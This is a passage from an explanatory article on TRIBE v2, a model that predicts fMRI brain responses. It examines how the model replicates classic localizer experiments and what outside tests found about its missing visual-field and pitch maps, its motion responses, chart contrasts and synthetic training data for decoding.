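The test would start by computing a group average and R_group separately for English, Mandarin and French. Each score needs its own noise ceiling because the groups differ in size. The hypothetical model from the earlier example, which explains 18% of the shared variance, would score 0.35 for the 49 English listeners (ceiling 0.84), 0.33 for the 35 Mandarin listeners (ceiling 0.79) and 0.32 for the 28 French listeners (ceiling 0.75).

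The researchers would then repeat the test with different inputs and look at auditory and language areas separately. Shuffling the embeddings among the words while keeping the timing intact would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of speech timing. Removing the text would not separate them, because the text input also marks when someone is speaking.

| Input to TRIBE v2 | What a good score for French listeners would mean |
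|---|---|
| Sound and text | The model predicts responses to French, but the reason is unclear |
| Sound only | Wav2Vec-Bert's embeddings are enough |
| Text only | The timing of words, their embeddings or both carry over from English |
| Text with shuffled embeddings | The timing of words is enough |

The stronger version of the claim requires the full model to beat both the sound-only version and one with sound and shuffled text, in language areas outside the auditory cortex. Results from English listeners would show how large that advantage should be. If text improved predictions by similar amounts for English and French but not at all for Mandarin, the likely cause would be Llama's weaker training in Chinese. Retraining TRIBE v2 on the same English brain data with a more multilingual text model would test that explanation. If Mandarin scores then rose to English levels, the embeddings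 would have been the limit, rather than the mapping from embeddings to brain responses.

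## Does it reproduce classic brain experiments?

TRIBE v2 broadly does. d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it the stimuli from several standard experiments, and the areas it predicted for faces, places, bodies, written characters and speech roughly matched those in human scans. This is the evidence behind Meta's claim about new tasks. However, the results of all these experiments were already well known, and the researchers had to alter some of the experiments considerably to fit the model.

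### Why a flashed picture is harder than a film

In a film, a face usually appears with a body, a voice and a room, so a model could predict activity in the brain's face area fairly well just by responding to voices. A controlled experiment removes such shortcuts by showing a face without sound or plot, and then perhaps a house. A model that relied on voices would predict little response to the silent face.

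The material is also unlike the training data, which consist of films, podcasts and short clips. None of the four training studies used isolated still pictures or lists of unrelated words, and the BoldMoments team deliberately left out static clips. Only Wen2017, with about 8% of the training hours, had no sound.

A brief picture also gives the video model little input. If the screen is blank between pictures, a one-second picture fills at most 16 of the 64 frames that V-JEPA 2 processes at a time.

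### Localizers and contrast maps

The human results come from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a French project that has scanned the same small group of volunteers on a series of tasks since 2014. *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping* (Pinho, Amadon and colleagues, 2018) presented the first recordings, from 12 people, as a basis for an atlas of brain functions. *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, second release of high-resolution fMRI data* (Pinho, Amadon and colleagues, 2020) added tasks on pain, speech and understanding other people's thoughts. According to EBRAINS's *Individual Brain Charting*, the fifth and largest release adds 18 tasks from 11 participants, many of whom have now spent close to 40 hours in the scanner.

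Many of these tasks are functional localizers, short experiments that find the brain area responding to one kind of stimulus. Laboratories use them because the exact location of an area, such as the face area, varies slightly from person to person. TRIBE v2 cannot replace localizers for this purpose because its zero-shot map is the same for everyone. The localizers serve here only to test the model.

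A localizer produces a contrast map, which shows the difference in response between conditions at each point, or vertex, on the cortex. Suppose a vertex in the early visual cortex responds at 0.8 to every kind of picture. Its contrast for faces is its response to faces minus its average response to the other categories, or 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A vertex in the face area might respond at 0.9 to faces, 0.6 to bodies, and 0.3 each to places and written characters. The other three average 0.4, so its contrast for faces is 0.5.

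This subtraction removes much of what makes brain responses to films predictable. A model can score fairly well on a film by predicting that visual areas become active whenever a lot happens on screen. Contrasting two kinds of picture cancels that shared response and leaves only the difference between the categories.

### The vision test

d'Ascoli and colleagues took pictures from two IBC tasks, FaceBody and Visu, and turned each one into a one-second video without movement. They presented one picture every eight seconds in random order and used the unseen-subject layer, so the output was a prediction for an average person.

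According to the methods section, they read the prediction five seconds after each picture appeared. For faces, the contrast at vertex v was

contrastᵥ = p̄ᵥ(faces, 5 s) − p̄ᵥ(other categories, 5 s)

where p̄ is the mean predicted response. A figure caption describes a different procedure, in which the researchers fitted a general linear model (a regression of the signal on the timing of each condition) to the whole predicted time series. The two procedures should highlight similar areas, but the numbers would differ.

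The predicted response rose along the ventral visual stream, the pathway on the underside of the brain that identifies objects, and peaked after five seconds. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as the expected response. But the timing is weak evidence, because they had built a five-second delay into the model. With that delay, even a model that responded to each picture immediately would peak at about that time.

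The locations are more informative. The model's maps included the four areas that neuroscientists associate with these categories:

| Pictures | Area | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Fusiform face area | Underside of the temporal lobe |
| Places | Parahippocampal place area | Underside of the brain, near the hippocampus |
| Bodies | Extrastriate body area | Side of the brain, towards the back |
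| Written characters | Visual word-form area | Underside of the brain, mainly on the left |

Written characters are perhaps the most surprising success. TRIBE v2's text input contains only spoken words, and these pictures were silent, so Llama could not have contributed. The model must have distinguished writing from other pictures using V-JEPA 2's embeddings, even after averaging away their spatial layout. Category tests suit the model in this respect, because a face's category doesn't depend on where it appears on the screen.

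### How closely do the visual maps match?

To compare the maps numerically, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the contrast within each of the 360 parcels and correlated the predicted values with the measured ones. They report a significant correlation but give the values only in charts. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists 0.64 for faces and 0.79 for places, but has no values for bodies or written characters. These numbers are best treated as approximate because the summary is a marketing page that doesn't explain how OwnYourAI obtained them.

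A correlation of 0.64 means that the predicted map accounts for about 41% of the variation between parcels in the human map, and a correlation of 0.79 means about 62%. These correlations are calculated across parcels, so they are not comparable with the R_group of 0.4 for HCP. Averaging over many pictures and participants also removes much of the noise that keeps scores for films low.

A few parcels can dominate such a correlation. If ten parcels stood out by six standard deviations in both maps and the values in the other 350 were unrelated noise, the correlation would still be about 0.49. A model could also miss a small area completely without lowering the correlation much. The researchers' charts therefore mark the relevant parcels in colour.

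Even a weak correlation can be statistically significant here. With 360 independent parcels, a correlation of about 0.10 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The parcels are not fully independent, because neighbouring parcels tend to respond alike, as do matching parcels in the two hemispheres. If the map contained only 40 independent values, the threshold would rise to about 0.31. Both of the listed correlations are above 0.31, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

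Two comparisons would make the scores easier to interpret. One is the correlation between maps from two halves of the IBC group, which would indicate how high a perfect model could score. The other is the correlation between mismatched maps, such as the predicted map for faces and the measured map for bodies. If this correlation were nearly as high as 0.64, the model would have found areas that respond to people and animals in general rather than to faces specifically. d'Ascoli and colleagues discuss neither comparison and do not say how the linear baseline did on these experiments.

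The parcels are also coarse. Each contains roughly 57 of the model's vertices, so a match shows that activity is in roughly the right place but is little evidence of its exact shape. The paper's key to the marked areas lists nine area names but only eight parcel labels, evidently because one of the four visual areas is missing its label. This doesn't affect the correlations, which use all the parcels.

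### The language tests

For language, the researchers tested four kinds of contrast. They also switched to the general linear model that the IBC team uses for human scans:

yᵥ(t) = Σₖ βᵥₖ xₖ(t) + εᵥ(t)

Here yᵥ(t) is the signal at vertex v, xₖ(t) is the response expected if the vertex reacted only to condition k, βᵥₖ is the strength of its reaction to that condition, and εᵥ(t) is the remaining signal. The contrast between two conditions is the difference between their β values. Dividing this difference by its standard error and converting the result gives a z-score.

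A z-score of 5 from TRIBE v2's predictions doesn't mean that an experiment with real people would also reach 5. The predictions contain none of the noise of a human scan, so their error term in the regression, ε, reflects only variation between stimuli and the regression's imperfect fit.

The easiest contrast was between speech and other sounds. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared film segments with and without speech, and separately compared recordings of speech with natural sounds. The strongest match was in A5, an auditory area that processes complex sounds. The superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the temporal lobe, and Broca's area matched less closely. OwnYourAI gives a correlation of 0.79 for speech versus no speech. A high score is unsurprising because the training data contain hundreds of hours of films and podcasts in which speech starts and stops.

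The contrast between emotional and physical pain is a harder test. Both conditions use sentences about people suffering, so most of the response to sound and language should cancel out. The model recovered two areas known from the human experiment: the temporo-parietal junction, which is active when people think about what others think or feel, and the middle temporal gyrus. The correlation was lower, at 0.50 according to OwnYourAI, so the predicted map accounts for 25% of the variation between parcels and differs considerably from the human map.

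The last two contrasts compared sentences with word lists, and complex sentences with simple ones. The model correctly predicted responses that leaned more towards the left hemisphere. It predicted stronger activity for sentences than for word lists in areas that process meaning, such as the temporo-parietal junction. The difference between complex and simple sentences appeared in areas associated with grammar, such as Broca's area. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe these results in words, and OwnYourAI lists no correlations for them.

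The timing of the language response is better evidence than the five-second peak for pictures. For ten-word sentences, the predicted signal began to rise after three seconds in the primary auditory cortex and then spread to the language network. The model has a built-in five-second delay, so its prediction for second 3 lines up with the stimulus two seconds before the sentence began. The model could predict a rise at that point only by using information from later in the recording, which its attention mechanism allows. It must have learned from the scans that the blood response starts well before the peak.

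### How the researchers changed the experiments

The model did not receive the same language experiments as the people in the scanner. The table shows the main changes.

| Contrast | Original material | What TRIBE v2 received |
|---|---|---|
| Speech against no speech | Segments of a film | Segments of the Algonauts videos |
| Emotional against physical pain | French sentences | English translations in a synthetic voice |
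| Sentences against word lists | French words | English translations in a synthetic voice |
| Complex against simple sentences | French sentences | English translations in a synthetic voice |

The first change matters most for the claim about new tasks. The original film was not available for download, so d'Ascoli and colleagues used segments of the Algonauts data, the *Friends* and film recordings from the training data. The paper doesn't specify whether the segments came from the part held out for validation. The researchers sorted the model's predictions by whether anyone was speaking and compared the result with a map from different people watching a different film. The maps' similarity is evidence of how widely the speech response is shared, but this was hardly a new task for the model, because the researchers had trained it to predict responses to *Friends*.

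For the sentence experiments, a text-to-speech program read the translations aloud, and a speech recognition program then determined when each word occurred. The IBC task with word lists and complex sentences is called RSVP, for rapid serial visual presentation, in which people read words one at a time on a screen. The model was therefore given speech, whereas the participants read text.

A synthetic voice may read a sentence with a natural melody and a list of words in a flatter, more halting way, in which case the contrast between the two conditions would not cancel out the effect of the voice's sound. TRIBE v2 could respond to that difference through its speech model, while the human participants, who were reading, responded to grammar and meaning. Running the simulation once with text alone and once with sound alone would show which input produced the match.

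Translating the sentences from French into English may have altered the contrast between complex and simple ones, because a construction that is difficult in one language may have a plain equivalent in the other. The researchers do not report checking whether the translated sentences still differed in complexity as intended. Such mismatches would normally weaken the contrast, so the model's success is somewhat more impressive if it occurred despite them. Because the sentences were translated, the test also provides no evidence about the model's performance in French.

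Llama's 1,024-word context could matter too, since it holds about a hundred ten-word items. Unless the researchers cleared it between items, a word's embedding also depended on many unrelated sentences and lists that came before.

Some details of the procedure are unclear. The methods section names IBC's Audio task as the source of the comparison between speech and natural sounds, but a figure caption names ArchiSocial. The description of the general linear model suggests that the researchers applied a standard blood response to predictions that already included one, which would delay the expected signal twice. This is probably a wording slip, since the software they used normally starts from event times.

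### Known answers

The researchers knew the result of every experiment in advance, but they did not fit the model to any IBC scans or give it the location of the face area, so the replications are not circular. In the vision test, both the participants and the kind of stimulus were new to the model, and it still identified the right areas, which shows that its predictions transfer from films to controlled pictures.

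But researchers who already know the answer can, even unintentionally, pick experiments that are likely to work and choose the analysis that gives the better map. d'Ascoli and colleagues used six tasks from the IBC collection, whose latest release alone added 18. Many of the others were unsuitable because they require participants to act or decide, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain how they chose among the rest or report any failed replications. Researchers can limit this freedom by writing down their predictions before they run the model, as Strawa did in a later outside test.

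The effects were also among the largest and most reliable in the field. Almost every healthy adult has category areas in the visual cortex, and other encoding models can reproduce them. For instance, *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* describes a 2025 project that used a model of visual responses to search for preferences beyond the familiar categories of faces, places, words, bodies and food. Its results are hypotheses for future scans to test.

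Tuckute and Fedorenko (2023) used an encoding model to design a new experiment whose outcome was unknown. Their team scanned people reading 1,000 varied sentences and trained the model on embeddings from a GPT language model. They then used it to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the language network. When they scanned new people with these sentences, the responses were strong or weak as predicted. Meta's paper contains no equivalent test for TRIBE v2.

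### Could it still be useful for planning experiments?

d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that TRIBE v2 can screen experimental protocols before anyone books a scanner. Such a tool need not be right every time, because a human experiment follows. In interviews for IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, TRIBE v2's developers cautioned that its predictions still require experimental testing. Takuya Ito, a researcher at IBM, described such models as a way to generate hypotheses faster, with verification still to come.

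Using the model to screen experiments saves less time the more often it predicts effects that do not exist. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for contrasts, 20 of which would show a real effect, and the model flags 14 of those 20. The table shows how the value of screening changes with the number of false alarms among the other 80. All the numbers are invented.

| False alarms | Ideas flagged | Share of flagged ideas with a real effect |
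|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 64% |
| 16 | 30 | 47% |
| 48 | 62 | 23% |

Without the model, 20% of scanned ideas would succeed. Screening with the model more than triples that rate in the first row but barely improves it in the last. In every row, the laboratory would discard six good ideas.

The IBC replications don't measure how often the model predicts a difference where none exists, because every contrast in them has a real effect in people. The model produces a map for any two sets of stimuli, even if the brain responds to both in the same way. Testing it on published experiments that found no difference, or on pictures from one category split at random, would help estimate this false-alarm rate.

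The model is also poorly suited to deciding how many people to scan. For a simple comparison of two conditions within the same people, a common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 7.85 / d²

where n is the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. An effect of d = 0.5 takes about 31 people, and one of d = 0.25 takes about 126. TRIBE v2 gives every new person the same prediction, so it provides no estimate of the variation. The average difference is unreliable too, because training shrinks predictions that are uncertain. The spatial correlations cannot reveal such errors, since they ignore the strength of a response.

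Screening is therefore easiest to defend when researchers are choosing between similar versions of an experiment, such as several sets of face pictures, because the model's errors may be much the same for each. It is riskier for unusual stimuli. Stanislaw Wozniak, another IBM researcher, told IBM Think that AI models are typically much less robust than brains in unforeseen circumstances.

Some neuroscientists object to the larger ambition of explaining the brain through simulated experiments. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania told IBM Think that people confuse an AI system's ability to predict with understanding. In the replications, for example, TRIBE v2 predicts more activity in Broca's area for complex sentences, but this alone doesn't show what the area computes or why complexity increases its activity. The model could still be a useful screening tool without answering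 those questions.

### Experiments the model cannot run

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the treatment of the brain as a passive observer as a more fundamental limitation than the missing senses. Much of experimental psychology depends on what people do with a stimulus. In one of IBC's own tasks, ArchiStandard, participants listen to sentences, subtract numbers in their heads or follow instructions to move, as Individual Brain Charting's *All tasks* describes. TRIBE v2 can process the spoken instruction to subtract, but it has no input for whether the listener actually does the calculation.

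The problem is clearest in attention experiments. Suppose people see a transparent face laid over a house and concentrate on one or the other. Activity in the brain's face area rises when they attend to the face. The model receives the same picture in both conditions, so it predicts no difference in activity unless its input also includes the instructions. Memory tasks raise a similar difficulty when a person must hold something in mind for longer than the model's 100-second window.

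The model has no input for touch, so it can process a sentence about a burned hand, as in the pain experiment, but not the burn itself. It therefore can't reproduce an experiment that applies heat to the skin, even though its outputs include the brain areas involved.

TRIBE v2 is limited by the slowness of fMRI. It can predict that a complex sentence will produce more activity than a simple one, but not when, to the millisecond, the brain registers a difficult word. Studying that timing requires electrical or magnetic recordings, which were not part of the model's training data.

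## What have outside tests with unfamiliar stimuli found?

TRIBE v2 predicts a response to motion in the correct part of the brain, but its predictions contain no map of where things appear on a screen and no map of pitch. Outside researchers found this by testing the model on stimuli such as flickering checkerboards, pure tones, business charts and computer-generated patterns. These are much less like films and podcasts than the faces and sentences in Meta's own tests. Meta's researchers have since tested the model on large collections of photographs.

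Several of these tests use still images, which researchers typically turn into three-second silent videos. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Meta's researchers call this use "significantly out-of-distribution", meaning very different from the model's training material.

### No map of the visual field

The early visual cortex forms a map of what a person sees. Things to the left of the point of gaze activate the right hemisphere, and neighbouring points in view activate neighbouring points on the cortex. The auditory cortex has a similar map of pitch. MT+, a small area on the side of the brain towards the back, responds to movement. Neuroscientists have confirmed all three findings many times, but Meta's localizer tests covered none of them.

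Strawa tested all three in a single-author preprint in November 2026. Before running the model, Strawa predicted that the visual map would be missing, except perhaps for a gradient from the centre of view outwards, and that motion would activate the correct area. Strawa left pitch as an open question. The stimuli were the ones laboratories use to map these areas in people: a checkerboard wedge that rotates like a clock hand, a ring that expands from the centre, checkerboards that flicker on one side of the screen, moving and motionless dots, and tones that sweep through five octaves.

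The analysis could miss a map that exists, so Strawa first ran the whole procedure on two versions of an artificial stand-in for TRIBE v2. In one, each visual vertex responded to its own spot on the screen and each auditory vertex to its own pitch. In the other, visual vertices received only overall properties of the image, such as how much of the screen the pattern covered, and auditory vertices received only whether a sound was playing. Both versions also responded to motion.

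| Measure | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the human map of direction from the centre of gaze (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.024 |
| Stronger response to the opposite side of the screen (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| Visual vertices that respond to the correct side | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Change in preferred pitch along the auditory cortex (−1 is a perfect gradient) | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.067 |
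| Spread of preferred pitch, in octaves | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Stronger response to moving dots in MT+ (effect size) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

On both kinds of map, TRIBE v2 resembles the stand-in that lacks such maps. To test whether a match could be due to chance, Strawa randomly rotated each predicted map over the brain's surface and counted how often the rotated version matched the human map at least as well as the original did. For direction from the centre of gaze (polar angle), about 60% of random rotations did so. Changing the width of the wedge or removing the audio input made no difference.

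The model's design predicts this failure, because TRIBE v2 averages V-JEPA 2's embeddings over the whole picture. In simplified form, suppose every checkerboard patch has the embedding c and every blank patch has the embedding b. The averages for a checkerboard on the left half of the screen and one on the right half are then

left: (c + b)/2  right: (b + c)/2

These numbers are the same for both sides, so the model makes the same prediction at every vertex whatever weights it has learned, and more training would not help. Strawa concludes that a version of TRIBE suited to such experiments would probably have to preserve the picture's layout all the way to the output.

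In real embeddings, a trace of position could survive the averaging, because V-JEPA 2 takes a patch's position into account when it computes the embedding. One of Strawa's measures may reflect such a trace. A rotating wedge passes each spot on the screen once per turn, but its orientation repeats twice, because a wedge pointing up and one pointing down are both vertical. In early visual areas, 74% of TRIBE v2's rhythmic response followed the once-per-turn rhythm, compared with 60% in the stand-in with maps and 48% in the one without. Part of TRIBE v2's prediction therefore follows the wedge's rotation, although it does not form a map like the human one. Strawa suggests that this part could be either a general response to the wedge's rhythm, with no spatial organization, or some coarse spatial information that survives the averaging. Further tests would be needed to distinguish between the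 two.

The result for eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze, is also unresolved. With the standard ring, the predicted map correlated at −0.129 with the human one, no better than chance. When Strawa redrew the ring to always cover the same area, the correlation rose to 0.47. It was 0.44 when Strawa set the stimulus to span half the usual visual angle and 0.76 when it spanned twice the usual angle. All three of these correlations were statistically significant.

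A true map of eccentricity should not depend on how the ring is drawn. A researcher who had tried only one of the redrawn rings could easily have reported that TRIBE v2 contains such a map. Strawa's explanation is that the averaged embeddings still change as the ring grows, because they reflect overall properties of the image. The constant-area test rules out the area covered as the only such property, and others could be the ring's width, the size of its checks or its distance from the edge of the frame. A weak but real eccentricity signal is also possible.

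### Pitch and motion

TRIBE v2 receives sound through a separate speech model, and no step averages that model's embeddings over pitch, so averaging over the picture cannot explain the missing map of pitch. d'Ascoli and colleagues do reduce the speech embeddings from 50 per second to two, but this blurs them in time, and a tone that lasts a few seconds keeps its pitch.

The model predicted clear activity throughout the auditory cortex in response to the tones, but nearly every vertex responded most to the same pitch, around 1,200 hertz. The middle half of the preferred pitches spanned only 0.14 octaves, or less than two semitones. Tones of equal physical strength can differ in perceived loudness, which might have affected the result, so Strawa also tested loudness-equalized tones and again found no gradient.

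The model's surface has only about 45 vertices in the primary auditory cortex, so the test could have missed a faint gradient. It would not have missed a strong one, since the same analysis recovered the stand-in's map almost perfectly. Strawa suggests three possible causes: training sound that was mostly speech and film soundtracks, the speech model's embeddings, or the way TRIBE v2 combines them. The first is plausible because high and low sounds usually occur together in a soundtrack. Activity across the whole auditory cortex then rises and falls in unison, so the model gains little by learning finer differences. Checking whether pitch can be recovered from the speech model's embeddings alone would help tell these explanations apart.

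Motion gave the opposite result. Strawa ranked all vertices by how much more they responded to moving dots than to motionless ones. About 45 of the top 205 vertices (22% of the top 1%) were in MT+. Chance would put about one there, because MT+ covers only 0.42% of the cortex. V-JEPA 2 learned from video, and an average over the picture can still show that something is moving, but not where.

The exact percentage depends on a minor technical choice, which is whether the model receives the videos' silent soundtrack. When Strawa removed the audio input, the share fell to 10.7%. That is still about 25 times the chance level, so the location is more reliable than the percentage. Strawa compared the predictions with published maps of an average brain, without scanning anyone, and did not modify the model to confirm the proposed causes.

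### Two kinds of chart

*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 on data charts by comparing its predictions with the results of a 2018 experiment by Walden and colleagues, who scanned 20 people looking at two kinds of chart. A bubble chart shows each data point as a separate circle, and a surface chart shows the same data as a shaded three-dimensional landscape. Walden and colleagues thought a landscape might engage brain processes that evolved for seeing terrain, and they did find stronger responses to surface charts in areas on the underside of the brain.

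Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, 60 pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and turned each chart into a three-second silent video. For each pair, they subtracted the model's predicted response to the bubble chart from its predicted response to the surface chart, then averaged the differences. Walden and colleagues had reported 14 clusters on the cortex where one kind of chart produced more activity. Nasirzadeh Orang and While checked whether the model also predicted more activity for that kind of chart in each cluster. It did in 7 of 9 clusters for the colour charts and 4 of 5 for the greyscale ones, or 11 of 14 in all.

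Someone flipping a coin for each cluster would do at least as well about 3% of the time:

P(11 or more of 14) = (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 2.9%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 matches.

This modest evidence is weaker than it looks because the clusters are not independent. Three of them lie in the fusiform cortex, on the underside of the brain, and two lie in the same part of the left occipital cortex, one for each set of charts. If the model is right about one of these, it will probably be right about its neighbours and counterparts too. In an extreme case, if the 14 clusters formed seven pairs that always matched or failed together, random guessing would produce at least 11 matches about 6% of the time (8 of 128 possible outcomes). Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since always answering "surface chart" would have produced eight matches.

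The matches were mostly in visual areas, where the predicted differences were also larger.

| Location | Clusters | Matches | Size of predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 8 | 7 | 0.019 to 0.142 |
| Frontal lobe and anterior cingulate | 5 | 4 | 0.011 to 0.021 |
| Parietal lobe | 1 | 0 | 0.038 |

For comparison, Nasirzadeh Orang and While ran the model on an ordinary colour video with sound. The middle 95% of its predictions for that video spanned about 0.9. The largest difference between the charts is about 16% of that range, and the smallest is about 1%. The model may have matched the direction of such tiny frontal differences by luck.

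TRIBE v2 also received only the charts, whereas Walden and colleagues' participants saw each chart with a multiple-choice question, which they answered at their own pace. Nasirzadeh Orang and While suggest that the missing question may partly explain the weak frontal predictions, because frontal areas help people hold information in mind, compare values and choose a response. They could have supplied the question as speech, but that would have simulated hearing the question rather than reading it. Adding the question in several ways and checking whether the frontal differences grow would test their explanation.

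They find it harder to explain the result in the left superior parietal lobe, which helps people direct attention in space. People showed more activity there for bubble charts, but the model predicted more for surface charts. The question people were answering could still matter, since finding an answer among separate circles may take more visual search than looking at a landscape. For greyscale charts, the model's predicted difference in this area was 0.146, larger than in any of the 14 clusters, yet Walden and colleagues reported no cluster there. A comparison that counts only the places where people showed an effect misses false alarms like this one.

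Some of the agreement may come from simple differences between the images. The colour surface condition placed two charts side by side, so its images had a different shape from the bubble charts, and the model squeezes every input into the same format. Nasirzadeh Orang and While also had to match brain regions by name, because the two studies divided the cortex differently.

### Images that excite one brain area

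The other tests start with a picture and predict the brain's response. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, worked in the opposite direction. They chose a brain area and searched for the picture that, according to the model, would excite it most. Starting from a random pattern, a computer made 3,000 small adjustments, each intended to increase

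score = mean response in the chosen area − mean response in the rest of the cortex

A small penalty discourages unnatural fine texture in the images. Without the subtraction, the search tends to produce images that excite many areas at once. Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each of seven visual areas, with the same settings throughout.

| Area | What it responds to in people | What the images looked like |
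|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | Small edges | Dense fields of small edges |
| V4, a later visual area | Curves and parts of shapes | Curves two to three times as large |
| MT, part of MT+ | Movement | Streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and jaw outlines |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines |

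The images for V2 and V3 fell between those for V1 and V4. Neighbouring areas were hard to tell apart, and the best image for V3 excited V4 more than V3 itself. The face and place areas were clearly distinct, because the best image for each lowered the predicted response in the other.

The streaks for MT are the most surprising result, because MT processes motion and a still image contains none. Human MT also responds to photographs that imply movement, such as a picture of a speeding car, and the model seems to have learned the same cues. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether the model's MT also responds to real movement, but Strawa later compared moving and motionless dots and found that it does.

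An image that maximizes a model's output may be a poor example of what the brain area responds to. The best image for the face area produced a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a real photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret this as the search exploiting quirks of the model, as happens with image classifiers. The photograph's low value is also a reason for caution, since it means a real face raised the face area's predicted response by less than a tenth of a standard deviation of the signal. Only one photograph was tested, though, and in greyscale.

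The interpretation of the images also depends on people who knew which area each image was for. Bladon and Bent disclose that, in their main figure, they replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face the procedure had ever produced. They ran no significance tests and did not compare their results with human scans. Asking volunteers to match the 35 images to the seven areas, without telling them the answers, would be an easy improvement. Scanning people while they view the images would test whether their brains respond as the model predicts.

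### Synthetic scans as training data

Yohann Benchetrit and colleagues at Meta tested whether TRIBE v2's predictions for photographs are good enough to help with decoding, which means identifying what a person saw from a brain scan. A decoder usually needs many hours of scans from one person. In June 2026, the team reported that adding TRIBE v2's predicted responses to photographs that person had never seen can partly make up for having fewer hours of scans.

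They used scans of four people from each of two public datasets. They took about 10 hours of training scans per person from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) and about 13 hours from BOLD5000. The test set contained only real scans. For each scan, the decoder ranked all the test photographs, and the researchers counted how often the right one was in the top ten.

Synthetic responses improved accuracy by up to 68%, mostly when real scans were scarce. Most of the gains below are for a simple linear decoder.

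| | NSD | BOLD5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans available in full | 10 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Accuracy with a tenth of the real scans plus synthetic responses, relative to all the real scans alone | 43% | 89% |
| Real scans needed to equal full accuracy with the help of synthetic responses | 7 hours | 4 hours |

A neural-network decoder, which started out stronger, gained less and still needed about 90% of the real scans to reach full accuracy on either dataset.

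The linear decoder did best with about four to eight synthetic responses for each real one, and accuracy stopped improving or fell beyond that. TRIBE v2 predicts an average person's response, so a decoder trained on too many of its predictions fits the average brain instead of the brain of the person being scanned. Benchetrit and colleagues identified the best ratios from the test results, so a laboratory that had to choose a ratio in advance would probably gain somewhat less. They recommend choosing it on separate validation data.

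The study's controls show that the synthetic responses contain information about individual photographs. Replacing them with random noice lowered accuracy, so a larger training set alone does not explain the gain. Pairing each synthetic response with the wrong photograph also lowered accuracy. With correct pairing, the linear decoder's accuracy was 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points higher on NSD and 3 to 7 points higher on BOLD5000, and it was higher for all eight people.

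The method barely works without any real scans. When trained only on synthetic responses, a linear decoder performed at chance on NSD and slightly above chance on BOLD5000, while the neural network was above chance on both. Slowly panning and zooming across each photograph gave about the same accuracy as holding it still, so the stillness of the pictures does not seem to be the main obstacle.

Benchetrit and colleagues also trained a system that draws a picture of what the person saw. Adding an equal number of synthetic responses to all the real scans improved seven of eight quality measures for all four NSD participants. The pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original photograph rose from 0.055 to 0.145. This seems odd, because that measure depends on where things are in the picture, and TRIBE v2 has little or no information about position. The synthetic data may have helped the system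 learn what photographs generally look like, or make better use of the position information in the real scans.

### What a stimulus is, where it is, and what people do with it

TRIBE v2's predictions carry over to unfamiliar material when the brain's response depends on what the stimulus is, such as a moving pattern, a face or a particular photograph, but fail when it depends on where the stimulus is. For example, the images that most strongly activate the model's V1 consist of small edges, as expected, but the model's V1 has no map of where those edges are. A laboratory could reasonably use TRIBE v2 to choose between two sets of face pictures, but not to plan an experiment that compares the left and right sides of the screen.

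Pitch fits this division less well. Strawa groups it with position because the brain arranges pitches along the cortex. But pitch is also part of what a sound is, so a model that represented sounds in enough detail could have learned that arrangement. The failure may come from a gap in the training data or the speech model, which a later version could fix without changing how it processes pictures.

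The evidence on whether TRIBE v2 can account for what people are asked to do is more indirect. No study has given it the same pictures with two different instructions and compared its predictions with scans. The chart study left the question out, so it shows only that some predictions hold up without it. The model's limited ability to account for instructions follows mainly from its design, which has no separate input for a person's goal. *Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics* describes a model with such an input.

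That model, PINC-Flow (2026), receives a written description of the experiment, including the instructions and the participant's movements. Its designers acknowledge that TRIBE v2 is better suited to preserving details of sights and sounds that a written description can miss.

Predicting what viewers choose to do is harder still. Sahu and Pandey ran TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and reduced its output to one number per second, the overall strength of the predicted brain response. They compared these numbers with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most. After they corrected for viewers' tendency to replay certain parts of a video, such as the opening, the average correlation was 0.058. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and about the same as the 0.040 they got from the soundtrack's loudness.

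In a more elaborate analysis, Sahu and Pandey trained a regression to predict replays from the whole pattern of predicted brain activity. On videos left out of training, it did no better than the average replay curve of the other videos, with both reaching a correlation of 0.47. The regression had learned the typical shape of a replay curve rather than which moments of a particular video appeal to people.

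Nobody scanned people watching the same videos, so these results do not show that the predicted brain responses were wrong. Real scans might not predict replays either. The public model also leaves out the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward. In earlier studies, measured activity there helped predict which songs and crowdfunding projects would succeed, so Sahu and Pandey propose repeating the test with a model that includes it.

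## What does the transfer show about shared structure in human brains?

The transfer shows that many people's brains respond to a film or story in partly the same way, and that a model can predict this shared response from the content. The localizer results show that the response is also laid out similarly in different brains, at least at the scale of whole areas. Neither result is strong evidence that brains process films and stories the way AI models do.

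### People respond alike, especially in sensory areas

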